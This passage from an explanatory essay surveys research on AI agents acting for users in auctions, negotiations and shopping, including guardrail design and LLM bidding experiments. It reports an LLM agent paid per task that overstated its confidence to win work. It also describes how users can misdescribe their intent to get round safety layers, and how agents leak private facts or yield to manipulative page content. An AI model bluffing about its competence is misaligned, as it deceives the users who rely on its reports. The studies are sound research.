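It measures how far the agent's response to an honest report falls short of the best response that any report would have produced. The most a user can gain by misreporting is

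G = (highest U(π(t)) over all possible reports t) − U(π(v)).

Dube proves that G always equals W. The reachable actions are exactly the actions π(t) that some report t produces, so the two maxima are the same. Honesty is therefore best exactly when the agent responds to an honest report with the best action it can reach, and Dube calls such an agent loyal. The advertiser's agent had a within-range regret of 60 dollars, whereas an agent that maximised value minus payments would have had none.

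The identity nearly restates its definitions, and Dube says it "generalizes and renames" earlier work. It is still useful because it shows which comparison matters to a user deciding what to report.

### Why total regret is the wrong measure

Total regret, R, compares the agent's action with the best action of all, reachable or not. Suppose a user values an item at 1 and bids in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A bid of b wins with probability b and earns b(1 − b) on average, so the best bid is 0.5, which earns 0.25. The form accepts reports of up to 1.6.

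| Agent's rule | Honest user earns | Best reachable payoff | W | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid half the reported value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bid the reported value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bid a quarter of the reported value | 0.1875 | 0.24 | 0.0525 | 0.0625 |
| Always bid 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |

The last agent might suit a supplier that also runs the auction and collects the payments. The agent ignores its user's report, so the user has no reason to lie. It is loyal by Dube's definition, though most people would not call it that. Dube recognises that an agent that always does the same thing is useless, and recommends aiming for both zero within-range regret and low total regret.

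*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) deals with this more directly. It studies platforms that learn from their users' behaviour, such as a social network whose users avoid clicking on a post they like for fear of getting too many similar ones. It defines an algorithm as trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to behave strategically and guarantees them a minimum average payoff. If that minimum were 0.2, the agent that always bids 0.9 would not meet this definition.

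Dube generated 60,000 random games with random sets of reachable actions to see how often the two kinds of regret differ. Within-range regret was lower than total regret in 58% of the games and zero in 20%. It averaged 1.17, compared with 1.64 for total regret. These percentages depend on how Dube generated the games, so they don't carry over to real markets, but they show that the difference isn't rare.

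Economists have long linked honesty to shared interests. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) study an informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth, and messages are more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more similar. Their receiver takes the sender's motives into account, whereas Dube's agent takes every report at face value.

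The question also matters for agents that interview their users. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) built language-model agents that ask bidders about their preferences in ordinary language and then bid for bundles of goods. In simulations, the best version reached nearly efficient outcomes with about a fifth as many questions as an older method. They assume that bidders answer truthfully, but in the auction they describe, the price of a bundle equals the value the agent has reported for it. A truthful bidder who wins therefore pays the full amount the bundle is worth to them, and would save money by understating its value if they could still win.

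### A cap that users can get around

A guardrail limits an agent's actions after the user has given instructions. Suppose the agent in the first-price auction bids half the reported value, which is ideal, and the supplier then caps every bid at 40% of the reported value. If a user with a value of 1 reports it honestly, the agent now bids 0.4 and the user earns 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 instead of 0.25. If the user reports 1.25, the agent bids 0.5 and the payoff returns to 0.25.

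The cap reduces honest users' payoff by 4% and doesn't restrain a user who knows about it. Dube observes that it leaves the same outcomes available and changes only what the number in the form means, though this isn't true for every user. A user with a value of 1.6, for example, would have to report 2 to get their best bid of 0.8, and the form doesn't accept 2.

Dube proves that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. Take a user whose best reachable action, before the guardrail, is a*, and suppose that no other reachable action is as good. The guardrail may remove reachable actions but can't add new ones. It then can't have all of these properties:

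- It binds, meaning that an honest report doesn't lead to a*.
- It keeps honesty optimal, meaning that no false report earns more than the honest one.
- It preserves the best outcome, meaning that some report still leads to a*.

To prove this, suppose that honesty is optimal and that some report still leads to a*. Before the guardrail removed some actions, a* was better than every other reachable action, so it is also better than every other action that remains. An honest report can therefore be optimal only if it leads to a*, and in that case the guardrail doesn't bind.

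"Binds" has an unusual meaning here. It depends on where the honest action ends up, whether or not the guardrail moved it. If the agent already bid only a quarter of the reported value, a guardrail that did nothing would count as binding.

Part of an honest user's loss is within-range regret, which a false report can recover. No report can recover the rest. The table shows both parts for the user with a value of 1.

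| Guardrail | Honest bid | Best reachable bid | Loss no report can recover | Loss a false report can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 40% of the reported value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Same cap, with reports limited to 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.0036 | 0.0064 |
| No bid above 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 |

Limiting reports to 1.1 reduces the temptation to lie but does not help the honest user. A supplier could therefore lower its agent's within-range regret just by narrowing the range of reports the form accepts.

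### Hard caps, filters and constraint-aware choice

The flat limit of 0.4 in the table is a hard cap that binds. It keeps honesty optimal but rules out the best outcome. Honesty is only weakly optimal because any report of 0.8 or more leads to the same bid, so the supplier still can't rely on reports in that range.

An output filter changes the action after the agent has chosen it. Users have a reason to lie if the filter changes the action that an honest report leads to, but a false report can still get them the best action, as with the 40% cap. Under constraint-aware choice, the agent knows which actions the guardrail allows and picks the best of them for the reported value. An honest report therefore gets the user the best allowed action, although the user loses the best outcome if the guardrail forbids it.

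Suppose the supplier allows only bids of 0.2 and 0.6. A filter that rounds other bids down turns the honest user's bid of 0.5 into 0.2, which earns 0.16. If the user reports 1.2 instead, the agent bids 0.6 and earns 0.24. An agent that accounts for the constraint when choosing its bid picks 0.6 for the honest user.

Dube's theorem gives a minimum for the total loss, but a poorly designed filter can cause a far larger one. In this example, the honest user loses 0.09 under the filter and 0.01 under constraint-aware choice. The designer's choice therefore affects the size of the loss as well as its form, although Dube describes the designer as choosing "the currency, not the total".

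Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove a similar-sounding result in which it is the agent that exaggerates. Their agent gains from acting alone but may do so only if it reports enough confidence. When its actual confidence in a task is below the threshold, it overstates that confidence whenever the gain exceeds the penalty for inaccuracy.

### Twenty-five language models in an auction

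In July 2026, Dube tested the prediction about filters on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The client's true value was 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300, and the ideal bid was half of it. The instructions asked the model to maximise the client's expected surplus, but didn't mention that Dube would then compress its bid by counting the first 40 in full and the rest at 40%. Dube gave each model 25 reported values, from 50 to 650, and compared the client's payoff from reporting the true value with the highest payoff from any report.

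For a client with a value of 200, a typical model bid 100, which the cap reduced to 64. The client then earned 29.0 on average, compared with 33.3 without the cap. The client could recover almost all of the difference by reporting a value of 375.

All 25 models had positive within-range regret. Averaged over the five true values, it ranged from 2.2 to 5.8. Seventeen models bid half the reported value every time, up to a ceiling of 300, so they had the same average regret of 5.79. Their clients did best by reporting 1.76 times their true value, on average. Ideal bids without a cap would have earned these clients 37.5, and they lost about 15% of that by reporting honestly. Some smaller models had lower regret, but only because they bid imprecisely.

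Dube also ran five of the models, one from each company, under second-price rules, where a client would have had no reason to lie if there were no cap. With the cap, the best reports were still inflated, by a factor of 1.54 on average.

Once a model bids half the reported value, the rest of the main result follows by arithmetic. A one-line program that halved the reported value would also have scored 5.79. The experiment shows that current models can bid sensibly in a simple auction, but it is weak evidence about guardrails in real products because Dube imposed the cap, as the paper acknowledges, and no human users took part.

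Dube tested constraint-aware choice on the same five models by offering each a menu of bids equal to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four chose half, which made honesty optimal. GPT-4o usually chose three quarters, so a client would have gained 9.39 on average by declaring about two thirds of the true value. The contrast with the filter is less informative than it looks, because the menu included the ideal bid for an honest client and so didn't restrict a model that chose well.

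In a harder version, Dube told the models the formula for the cap and asked them to allow for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did this almost perfectly, with within-range regrets of 0.00 and 0.09. The other three miscalculated and had regrets between 9.0 and 14.1, worse than when they hadn't known about the cap. Choosing well under a known constraint therefore depends on the agent's ability to work out what the constraint implies.

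Dube also rescored the original bids with a flat limit of 40. Within-range regret fell to zero for all 25 models, but clients earned an average of 16.2 less than they would have with ideal bidding. An honest client would have earned about 21 under this limit, compared with about 32 under the cap that rewarded lying when using one of the seventeen models. The flat limit was much stricter, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two designs, but it does show that a guardrail can make honesty optimal and still leave honest users worse off.

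### When rivals respond

Kolumbus and Nisan found a reversal between first-price and second-price auctions that depends on how rivals learn. Dube presents this reversal as a special case of the identity, despite holding the other agents' play fixed.

On the definitions above, passing Dube's test doesn't guarantee that honesty is best. In the second-price auction, the first user has a value of 0.4 and the second, who is honest, has a value of 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the first user is honest too, the second user's agent ends up spreading its bids evenly between 0.4 and 0.5. Against those bids, the first user can't win at a price below 0.4, so no action earns them anything and within-range regret is zero. By Dube's test, the agent is loyal and honesty is best. Yet the first user can earn about 0.13 per auction by declaring a value of 1, because this changes how the second user's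 agent bids.

The same result holds in the quantity game that Kolumbus and Nisan analysed. Firm 1's agent has no within-range regret, yet firm 1 gains by understating its cost.

The identity can cover these cases if we define the action as the entire learning program, including the declared number, and the payoff as what that program earns in the long run while the rivals' programs respond. G still equals W by the same proof, and in the auction W is now 0.13. But then an agent that faithfully learns the best reply to its rivals counts as disloyal, because it doesn't exaggerate its user's value on its own initiative. To be loyal in this sense, it would have to steer its rivals, which requires knowing how they learn.

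Dube's claim therefore holds only if loyalty means much more than serving the user well in each round. Users of ordinary learning agents can't assume that honesty is best just because their agent is doing its job. The identity works best where no rival reacts, as with the advertiser's cost target, or where each user is too small to affect the others.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports an experiment in which both explanations for a profitable lie are possible. Language models bargained over a supply contract as buyer and seller, and each round of delay multiplied the profits by a patience factor. An agent could be told a different factor from its user's true one. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers, on average, when told 0.9. As buyers, four did best with the true figure, three with a higher one and two with a lower one. When the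 true factor was 0.9, the highest figure tested, all nine models did best as sellers with the true figure, but five did better as buyers with a lower one.

Both agents saw the declared factors, so a false one could change the counterpart's offers as well as the agent's own. A seller who seems willing to wait may get a better offer even if the seller's agent has no flaw. Liang and Xu leave the case where both users misreport to future work.

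Judging a guardrail one user at a time can also miss the harm it does. Dube gives an example in which two agents each hunt either stag or hare. Hunting hare always earns 3. Hunting stag earns 4 if both agents do it and nothing otherwise. If the other agent is equally likely to do either, hare is the better choice, since stag earns only 2 on average. A guardrail that forbids hunting stag therefore seems to harm neither user. But if both users had directed their agents to hunt stag, they would have earned 8 in total instead of the 6 they earn with the guardrail, and neither would have gained by switching.

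### Guardrails that protect other people

In the trilemma, losing the user's best outcome is a drawback, but many guardrails exist because that outcome is bad for someone else. Suppose a shopping agent may buy at most four concert tickets per customer, and a reseller wants forty. A hard limit rules out the reseller's best outcome, as intended, and gives the reseller no reason to lie. It also stops a teacher from buying the thirty tickets she needs for a school trip.

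If the agent makes an exception for anyone who says they are buying for a school, and it can't check the claim, the teacher gets the tickets but resellers also have a reason to lie to get them. The trilemma applies to each user separately, but the designer has to set one rule for users whose honest reports deserve different answers.

This problem arises with language models when the same information can serve good or bad ends. Dube argues that a safety layer gives users a reason to misdescribe their purpose if it changes the model's answer to an honest request but users can still get the answer they prefer by describing their purpose differently. Dube presents this as an interpretation of the theorem, and the auction experiment didn't test any model's own safety training.

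*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that how users describe a task matters. It uses 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same while the stated intent is benign, ambiguous or malicious. Models with similar average safety scores differed considerably in how often they stayed safe across all three versions of a task. Their responses to ambiguous requests were also unstable under small changes of wording. The study didn't measure whether users take advantage of this, but any model that responds to intent, as it is supposed to, gives people with bad intentions a reason to hide them.

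A designer can reduce that incentive by limiting the answer itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The method multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so the model does best by giving the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. This resembles constraint-aware choice. In controlled comparisons, models trained this way answered ambiguous requests more safely and were more helpful overall than models trained to decide whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent.

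If the same limit applies to everyone, a user gains little from a false description. But under OpenAI's policy, the model declines when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if it would give the same general information to someone else. That user does better by hiding the intention, and there seems to be little reason for a designer to want honesty to be the best choice for them.

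## Can the supplier, or the agent itself, game the user?

A seller that wants to exploit a bidding agent needs to know what each bid is worth to the agent and roughly how the agent learns. An advertising platform that supplies the agent knows both from the start, because it wrote the learning rule and chose the objective, and the advertiser entered a value or a target. An advertiser who truthfully declares that a conversion is worth 10 dollars has told the platform the highest price it could charge.

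A platform could abuse this position by supplying an agent that always bids too much, but advertisers might notice. They would find it harder to spot a platform that runs a good agent but adjusts the auction around it.

### When the auctioneer can change the rules

Mehta and Perlroth (2023), who both work at Google, show in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* that distrust of the auctioneer could explain why many advertisers set a target for average cost. The choice is puzzling because an advertiser who wants profit should bid the value of a conversion in every second-price auction, and a target for average cost gives only indirect control over the price of the last conversion.

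Their game has four stages. The platform announces a second-price auction with a reserve price. The advertiser declares either a bid per conversion or a target for average cost. The platform may then change the reserve price, and the auction runs. The platform has "commitment" if something stops it from changing the reserve price after the advertiser's declaration.

Suppose a conversion is worth 10 dollars to an advertiser who has no rivals. Websites set minimum prices spread evenly from 0 to 10 dollars, so a bid of 1 dollar wins 10 conversions, a bid of 2 dollars wins 20, and so on.

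| Advertiser declares | Final reserve | Conversions | Total paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid of 10, platform keeps a reserve of 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Bid of 10, platform can change the reserve | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bid of 5, platform can change the reserve | 5 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Target of 5, platform can change the reserve | 0 | 100 | 500 | 500 |

A platform that can change the reserve price will raise it to whatever the advertiser bids. The advertiser then pays its full bid for everything it wins, as in a first-price auction, so its best choice is to bid 5 and give up half the conversions.

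With a target of 5, the platform earns 5 dollars per conversion and can earn more only by selling more. A higher reserve would raise the price of the cheap conversions, leaving the agent less room under the target to buy expensive ones. With a reserve of 4, the agent could bid no more than 8 and would buy 80 conversions instead of 100. The platform therefore leaves the reserve at zero. The advertiser declares 5 in both formats but earns twice as much when it is declared as a target.

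Mehta and Perlroth prove that a target also beats a bid when there are rival bidders, provided the platform can set a separate reserve for each query and each bidder. Whatever number an advertiser would have bid, it can declare that number as a target instead. The platform could then reproduce the bid's outcome by setting this advertiser's reserve equal to the target. If the platform prefers another outcome, Mehta and Perlroth show that it must collect at least as much from this advertiser as before. Since the average cost per conversion can't exceed the target, the advertiser must get at least as many conversions.

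The platform often gains from targets too. In the example, its revenue doubles from 250 to 500 dollars. Mehta and Perlroth say that this ratio has no upper limit, but in the family of examples they use to prove it, the ratio never exceeds 2.72. They put the best bid at v/(n+1), where v is the advertiser's value and n describes how prices are distributed, but it should be nv/(n+1). Their claim is still true, for example when nearly all queries cost only slightly less than the advertiser's value. When most queries are cheap, the platform may prefer bids. In one of their examples, an advertiser with a value of 100 brings in 9 through a bid and only 4.6 through a target.

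A platform that could commit to a reserve price would do even better. If it knows only that advertisers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $10, its best reserve is $5, provided advertisers believe the platform will stick to it.

| | Platform's average revenue | Advertiser's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Binding reserve of 5 | 208 | 83 |
| Changeable reserve, advertisers declare targets | 167 | 167 |
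| Changeable reserve, advertisers declare bids | 83 | 83 |

The platform needs advertisers to trust that it will keep its reserve at 5. If they expect the reserve to fall to zero, they declare targets of half their value, none of them above 5, and the platform would sell practically nothing even if it did keep the reserve at 5.

The model assumes that the platform may break its promise about the reserve but will keep its promise about the target. This is reasonable if advertisers can check their average cost on the bill, but less so if the platform also counts the conversions. Mehta and Perlroth acknowledge that repeated dealings, experiments and outside audits can reduce the problem in real markets. They also mention simpler reasons for choosing targets: some advertisers care about volume, and a target is easier to set and check.

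### What a court found about Google

Israel, in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, reproduces findings from a US federal court's August 2024 ruling on Google's conduct in search advertising. The court found that Google had monopoly power over text ads on general search engines and had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level." It also found that the product had become worse, because advertisers receive less information about which searches triggered their ads and can no longer opt out of keyword matching, which extends an ad to searches other than the exact words the advertiser chose.

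These findings establish that Google could raise prices and did, but not that it read an advertiser's bid and then raised that advertiser's reserve price, as the platform does in Mehta and Perlroth's model. The finding about reports still matters for delegation, because an advertiser that knows less about what its agent bought is less likely to notice that the rules have changed.

The same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruled on remedies in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google must disclose changes to its ad auctions, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. Google may still make those changes, so the requirement does not commit it to fixed auction rules. If a reserve price rises in response to bids under an unchanged formula, that might not count as a change.

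### Recommending a product or choosing one

Shopping software raises a similar conflict, because a platform that earns commission on sales also designs the software that helps people buy. A shopper can lose out even if the software ranks every product honestly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) compares an assistant, which recommends the two best products and leaves the choice to the shopper, with an agent, which picks the best product for the shopper to approve. Both have data on a product that the platform doesn't host and on how much each shopper cares about quality. The platform's revenue doesn't affect the ranking.

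In this model, shoppers who compare two products themselves give full weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, differs more in proportion, and too little weight to the other. Sellers set their prices with this in mind.

In one example, three photo-editing programs cost nothing to copy. The keenest shopper values A at $2,000, B at $1,200 and C at $1,000. Every other shopper values all three at some fraction of these amounts, and the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When price stands out, shoppers count only 65% of a program's value. Without AI, they see only A and C. The model gives these equilibrium prices and results, in dollars.

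| | No AI | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | 371 | 277 | 426 |
| Price of B | not shown | 33 | 51 |
| Price of C | 93 | 14 | 21 |
| A shopper with a fraction of 0.45 buys | A | B | B |
| That shopper's gain (value minus price) | 529 | 507 | 489 |
| Average gain of all shoppers | 659 | 750 | 665 |
| Average sales that earn the platform commission | 239 | 158 | 243 |

The shopper in the middle rows values A at 900 dollars, B at 540 and C at 450. Without AI, the shopper counts the 450-dollar difference in value between A and C as 293, and so pays the extra 279 for A. The assistant correctly recommends A and B. The shopper counts the 360-dollar difference in value between them as 234, which is less than the price difference of 243, and so buys B. The shopper gains 507 dollars from B, but would have gained 623 from A, whose price had fallen by 94.

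Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. In the example, it makes about 4% of shoppers lose between 5 and 36 dollars each, while the average shopper gains. The assistant could have helped this shopper with a worse shortlist, because the shopper would have bought A if it had been shown next to C. The most accurate pair of recommendations doesn't always lead to the best purchase, and a supplier with worse motives could use the same effect to steer people towards whatever pays it most.

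An agent removes the faulty comparison, and at the assistant's prices it would have bought A for this shopper. But sellers know that the agent gives quality its full weight, so the maker of A charges more. At the new prices B really is the better buy, and the shopper is worse off than under either alternative. In this example, every shopper buys the same program through the agent as through the assistant but pays 54% more.

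The bottom two rows show the conflict of interest. The platform earns commission only on the two programs it hosts, so it does best by hosting A and C when there is no AI, and A and B when there is. Given these choices, it prefers the agent to the assistant, whereas shoppers on average prefer the assistant. In every case where Guo and colleagues can compare the two, the platform earns at least as much from the agent as from the assistant. In some other cases, the AI design the platform likes best leaves both it and shoppers worse off than having no AI.

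An assistant can also raise the prices of the products a platform hosts. Suppose the platform hosts A and B, and the assistant brings in C. The maker of B charges everyone the same price, so to win shoppers from C, it must also charge less to those who compare B with A. It may prefer to give up on winning shoppers from C. When it does, A faces less competition from B, and both products cost more than they would without AI.

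Guo and colleagues don't test any of this on real shoppers. They also assume that a person who makes mistakes when comparing two products makes none when approving a single one, which favors the agent.

### An agent that wants the job

The software in these models has no stake in the outcome. An agent can acquire a stake if its supplier earns money whenever people use it and trains it, perhaps unintentionally, to encourage use. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee for every task the user hands over, whether or not it succeeds. Lovén and colleagues' agent faced a penalty for overstating its confidence, but only reputation restrains this one.

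Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user. Doing it personally costs 5 and always works. The agent charges 1 and may fail, so the user should delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. Tasks are either easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of success, or hard, with a 20% chance. The agent knows which kind each task is and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able, which would make more of the tasks easy for it. The user sees how the agent performs only after delegating.

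In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect and reports high confidence on every task. If half of all tasks are easy, the user should still trust a high report as long as the agent is at least 25% likely to be honest. Below 25%, too many high reports are bluffs, so the user should ignore them.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in the earlier round either. Even easy tasks sometimes fail, so if users expected every agent to be honest, they would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck, and an agent could bluff without penalty.

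How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on how secure its reputation is. The results below apply when the user delegates after a high report but not after a low one.

- If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task.
- If one failure would end that trust, it bluffs on every hard task only when the current fee matters enough compared with the next one. With a 20% chance of success, the current fee has to count for more than 0.8 times the next.
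- A more patient agent in the same position bluffs on some hard tasks. A better reputation makes it bluff more often, because users find bad luck easier to believe.

An agent might also understate its confidence to avoid a task that would expose it. But this can help the agent only if users see low reported confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence, which requires them to think that most agents are strategic.

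Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the strategic agent's position and told it its true chance of success, so that it couldn't be mistaken about its ability. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts that an agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how likely users were to delegate after a high report, putting the chance at 68% on average when it was 100%.

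The effect persisted when the model had to judge its own ability on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% in it.

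When agents in the two-round game follow the model's reporting rule, users who believe the reports lose 68% of what they would have gained from honest agents. Users who understood the rule and responded perfectly could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information users need.

The experiment built in the incentive, so it shows how a model responds to a fee, not how often commercial agents have such an incentive. Refunding the fee for failed tasks wouldn't remove the incentive, because an agent that loses the job earns nothing either. The agent would have to lose money when it fails. With a fee of 1 for success and a penalty of 1.5 for failure, the agent in the example would expect to lose 1 on a hard task and gain 0.75 on an easy one, so it would have no reason to bluff.

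### What the law requires of suppliers

The common law has long dealt with human agents who have their own interests. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Without the principal's informed consent, the agent may not take the other side of the deal or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. A human broker who learned the most a client would pay and then helped the seller raise the price to that amount would plainly breach this duty.

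A duty of loyalty is harder to apply to software, because the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. Any such duty would have to fall on the supplier. But a supplier is legally an agent only if it has agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control, even if its product is called an "agent".

Consumer law applies whether or not the supplier is an agent, but it mostly addresses deception. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, and a paid recommendation presented as impartial advice can be deceptive. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits search results that conceal paid advertising or payment for a higher ranking. It defines ranking without regard to the technology used, so it plausibly covers a shortlist in a chat window. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been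 able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, without going to court first.

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives business users some protection too. The largest platforms must tell advertisers, on request, what they paid for each ad and which metrics determined the price. These platforms also may not favour their own products in rankings. None of these rules would help the shopper who switched from A to B, because nobody paid for the recommendation and the ranking was correct.

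The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that certain online companies should be "information fiduciaries", owing their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. The case is stronger for delegated agents than for most websites. Disclosure does little for someone who delegated a choice to avoid reading the small print, and a contract can't anticipate every way a supplier might favour itself. A duty of loyalty would let a court judge such conduct afterwards.

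Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from the practices that harm users. Delegation adds another difficulty, because a platform often runs the agents of rival bidders in the same auction. If Dube's loyal agent has to steer its rivals, the platform can't be loyal to all the bidders. Even an agent that is loyal to each user separately can raise the prices everyone pays, as the shopping agent did.

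A narrower duty that only forbade a platform to use what advertisers declare when setting their reserve prices would benefit the platform in Mehta and Perlroth's model, because advertisers would then believe the reserve price it announced, which they had no reason to do before. In the example with values between 0 and 10 dollars, the platform could announce a reserve of 5 dollars. Its average revenue would rise from 167 to 208 dollars, and the average profit of advertisers who had been declaring targets would fall from 167 to 83 dollars.

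## What happens when the delegate is a language model?

A user who delegates a purchase or negotiation to a language model gives it instructions in ordinary sentences instead of entering numbers in a form. The model follows them in ways it learned in training, which its supplier designed to produce a general assistant. Unless someone has given it a memory, it starts each deal with no record of the last one.

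A language model that doesn't learn from past transactions avoids some of the dangers described so far. The seller who gave an item away and then charged steeply exploited the agent's running totals of past payoffs, which such a model doesn't keep. But it also lacks the guarantees that come with learning. A no-regret agent eventually stops overpaying, whereas a language model with a costly habit may keep it until the supplier releases a new version. A counterpart can also try out wordings until one works, then use it against everyone who has the same model.

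Results that don't depend on the agent learning apply more easily to language models. Dube's identity holds for any fixed rule that turns reports into actions, including the language models whose bids Dube capped. Liang and Xu found that misreporting to a language model can benefit the person who misreports when the counterpart also sees the report. Instructions in prose still leave things out, as contracts do. A language model can fill many of the gaps with common sense about what people usually want, and would probably avoid the vase that a box-moving robot ignores. But a particular user may want something different.

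An agent may get a bad deal because it pursued the user's goal badly or because it pursued something else, such as being open and agreeable. A more capable model should do better in the first case, but not necessarily in the second. Few experiments clearly distinguish these causes, and suppliers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the exact rates they report soon go out of date.

### Leaked budgets and false urgency

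*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents roughly 10,000 test situations in which an agent deals with someone whose interests differ from its user's. In one kind, the agent has a file containing some facts it needs to share and others that would help the other side. After the agent replies, a second language model without access to the file tries to reconstruct the private facts from the reply. A third model scores how much the second recovered, giving more weight to more damaging facts. In the other kind, the agent makes a choice, such as an investment, after reading material that includes manipulative claims. The choice counts as correct if it is the one the genuine evidence supports.

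In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. When giving financial advice, it changed its recommendation in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, although it had the information that the user needed ready cash. The table gives results for five models, with figures after special training for the three small ones.

| | Private facts recovered | After training | Correct choices | After training |
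|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | | 88% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | | 84% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 54% | 66% |

The training rewarded replies that advanced the user's task and penalised them for leaking information the opposing model could recover. The small models also got better at the task, so they didn't protect the user merely by refusing to talk. Huang and colleagues found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates before and after training, so the models didn't start lying instead. Most of the remaining leaks came from supporting facts that nobody had asked for.

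Simply asking the models to be loyal had mixed effects. It cut leakage from 37% to 19% for Llama and from 19% to 16% for GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more. It also raised Qwen's correct choices to 73%, more than training did.

General ability doesn't seem to be what the small models lacked. Training Qwen on mathematics instead made it better at mathematics, but it then made fewer correct choices when manipulated. The leaks therefore look more like a difference of objective, because a habit of answering fully serves most users well but harms this one. The wrong choices that remained after training look more like failures of skill, because the trained models relied less on fabricated claims but sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence.

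### What moves a shopping agent

A seller can also influence an agent through the page it reads, without talking to it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. They told the agents only to choose something good for a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so that they could measure how much each feature changed the agents' choices.

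The first two rows of the table follow from their estimates for eight identical products, each of which would sell 12.5% of the time if position made no difference. The other rows show what happens to a product that would otherwise sell 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | 27% (top row, second) | 37% (top row, first) | 20% (top row, third) |
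| Worst position | 3% (bottom row, first) | 4% (bottom row, third) | 6% (bottom row, second) |
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A seller with the "Overall Pick" label could raise its price by 65% when the shopping agent is GPT-4.1, and by 138% when it is Gemini 2.5 Flash, without losing sales. The shop awards that label and decides the order of the products, so it can steer purchases even if it didn't supply the agent. A seller loses some sales from the "Sponsored" label, but may gain more from the better position that comes with a paid placement.

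Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect, which also persisted when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page. But adding an instruction to prioritise price did weaken the effect of "Overall Pick", so a user can correct some of these tendencies by stating a preference.

Some of the mistakes were clearly failures of skill. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time, though no ordinary preference would lead a user to pay more for the same product. When one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. The models' response to the "Overall Pick" label is harder to classify, because a shop's endorsement may contain information about quality.

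Allouah and colleagues also gave another language model the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but some produced large gains, such as 24 percentage points for a phone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was buying. Across all products, the average gain was 3 to 6 points, depending on the buying model. Such gains may not last, since a new version of the buying model can have different biases. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top one.

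### The first offer usually wins

In the mock shop, agents couldn't ask questions about the products. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which businesses had agents too. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers could search among 300 restaurants or building contractors, ask them questions and accept their offers. Each customer needed particular items and amenities, and an order that lacked any of them was worthless.

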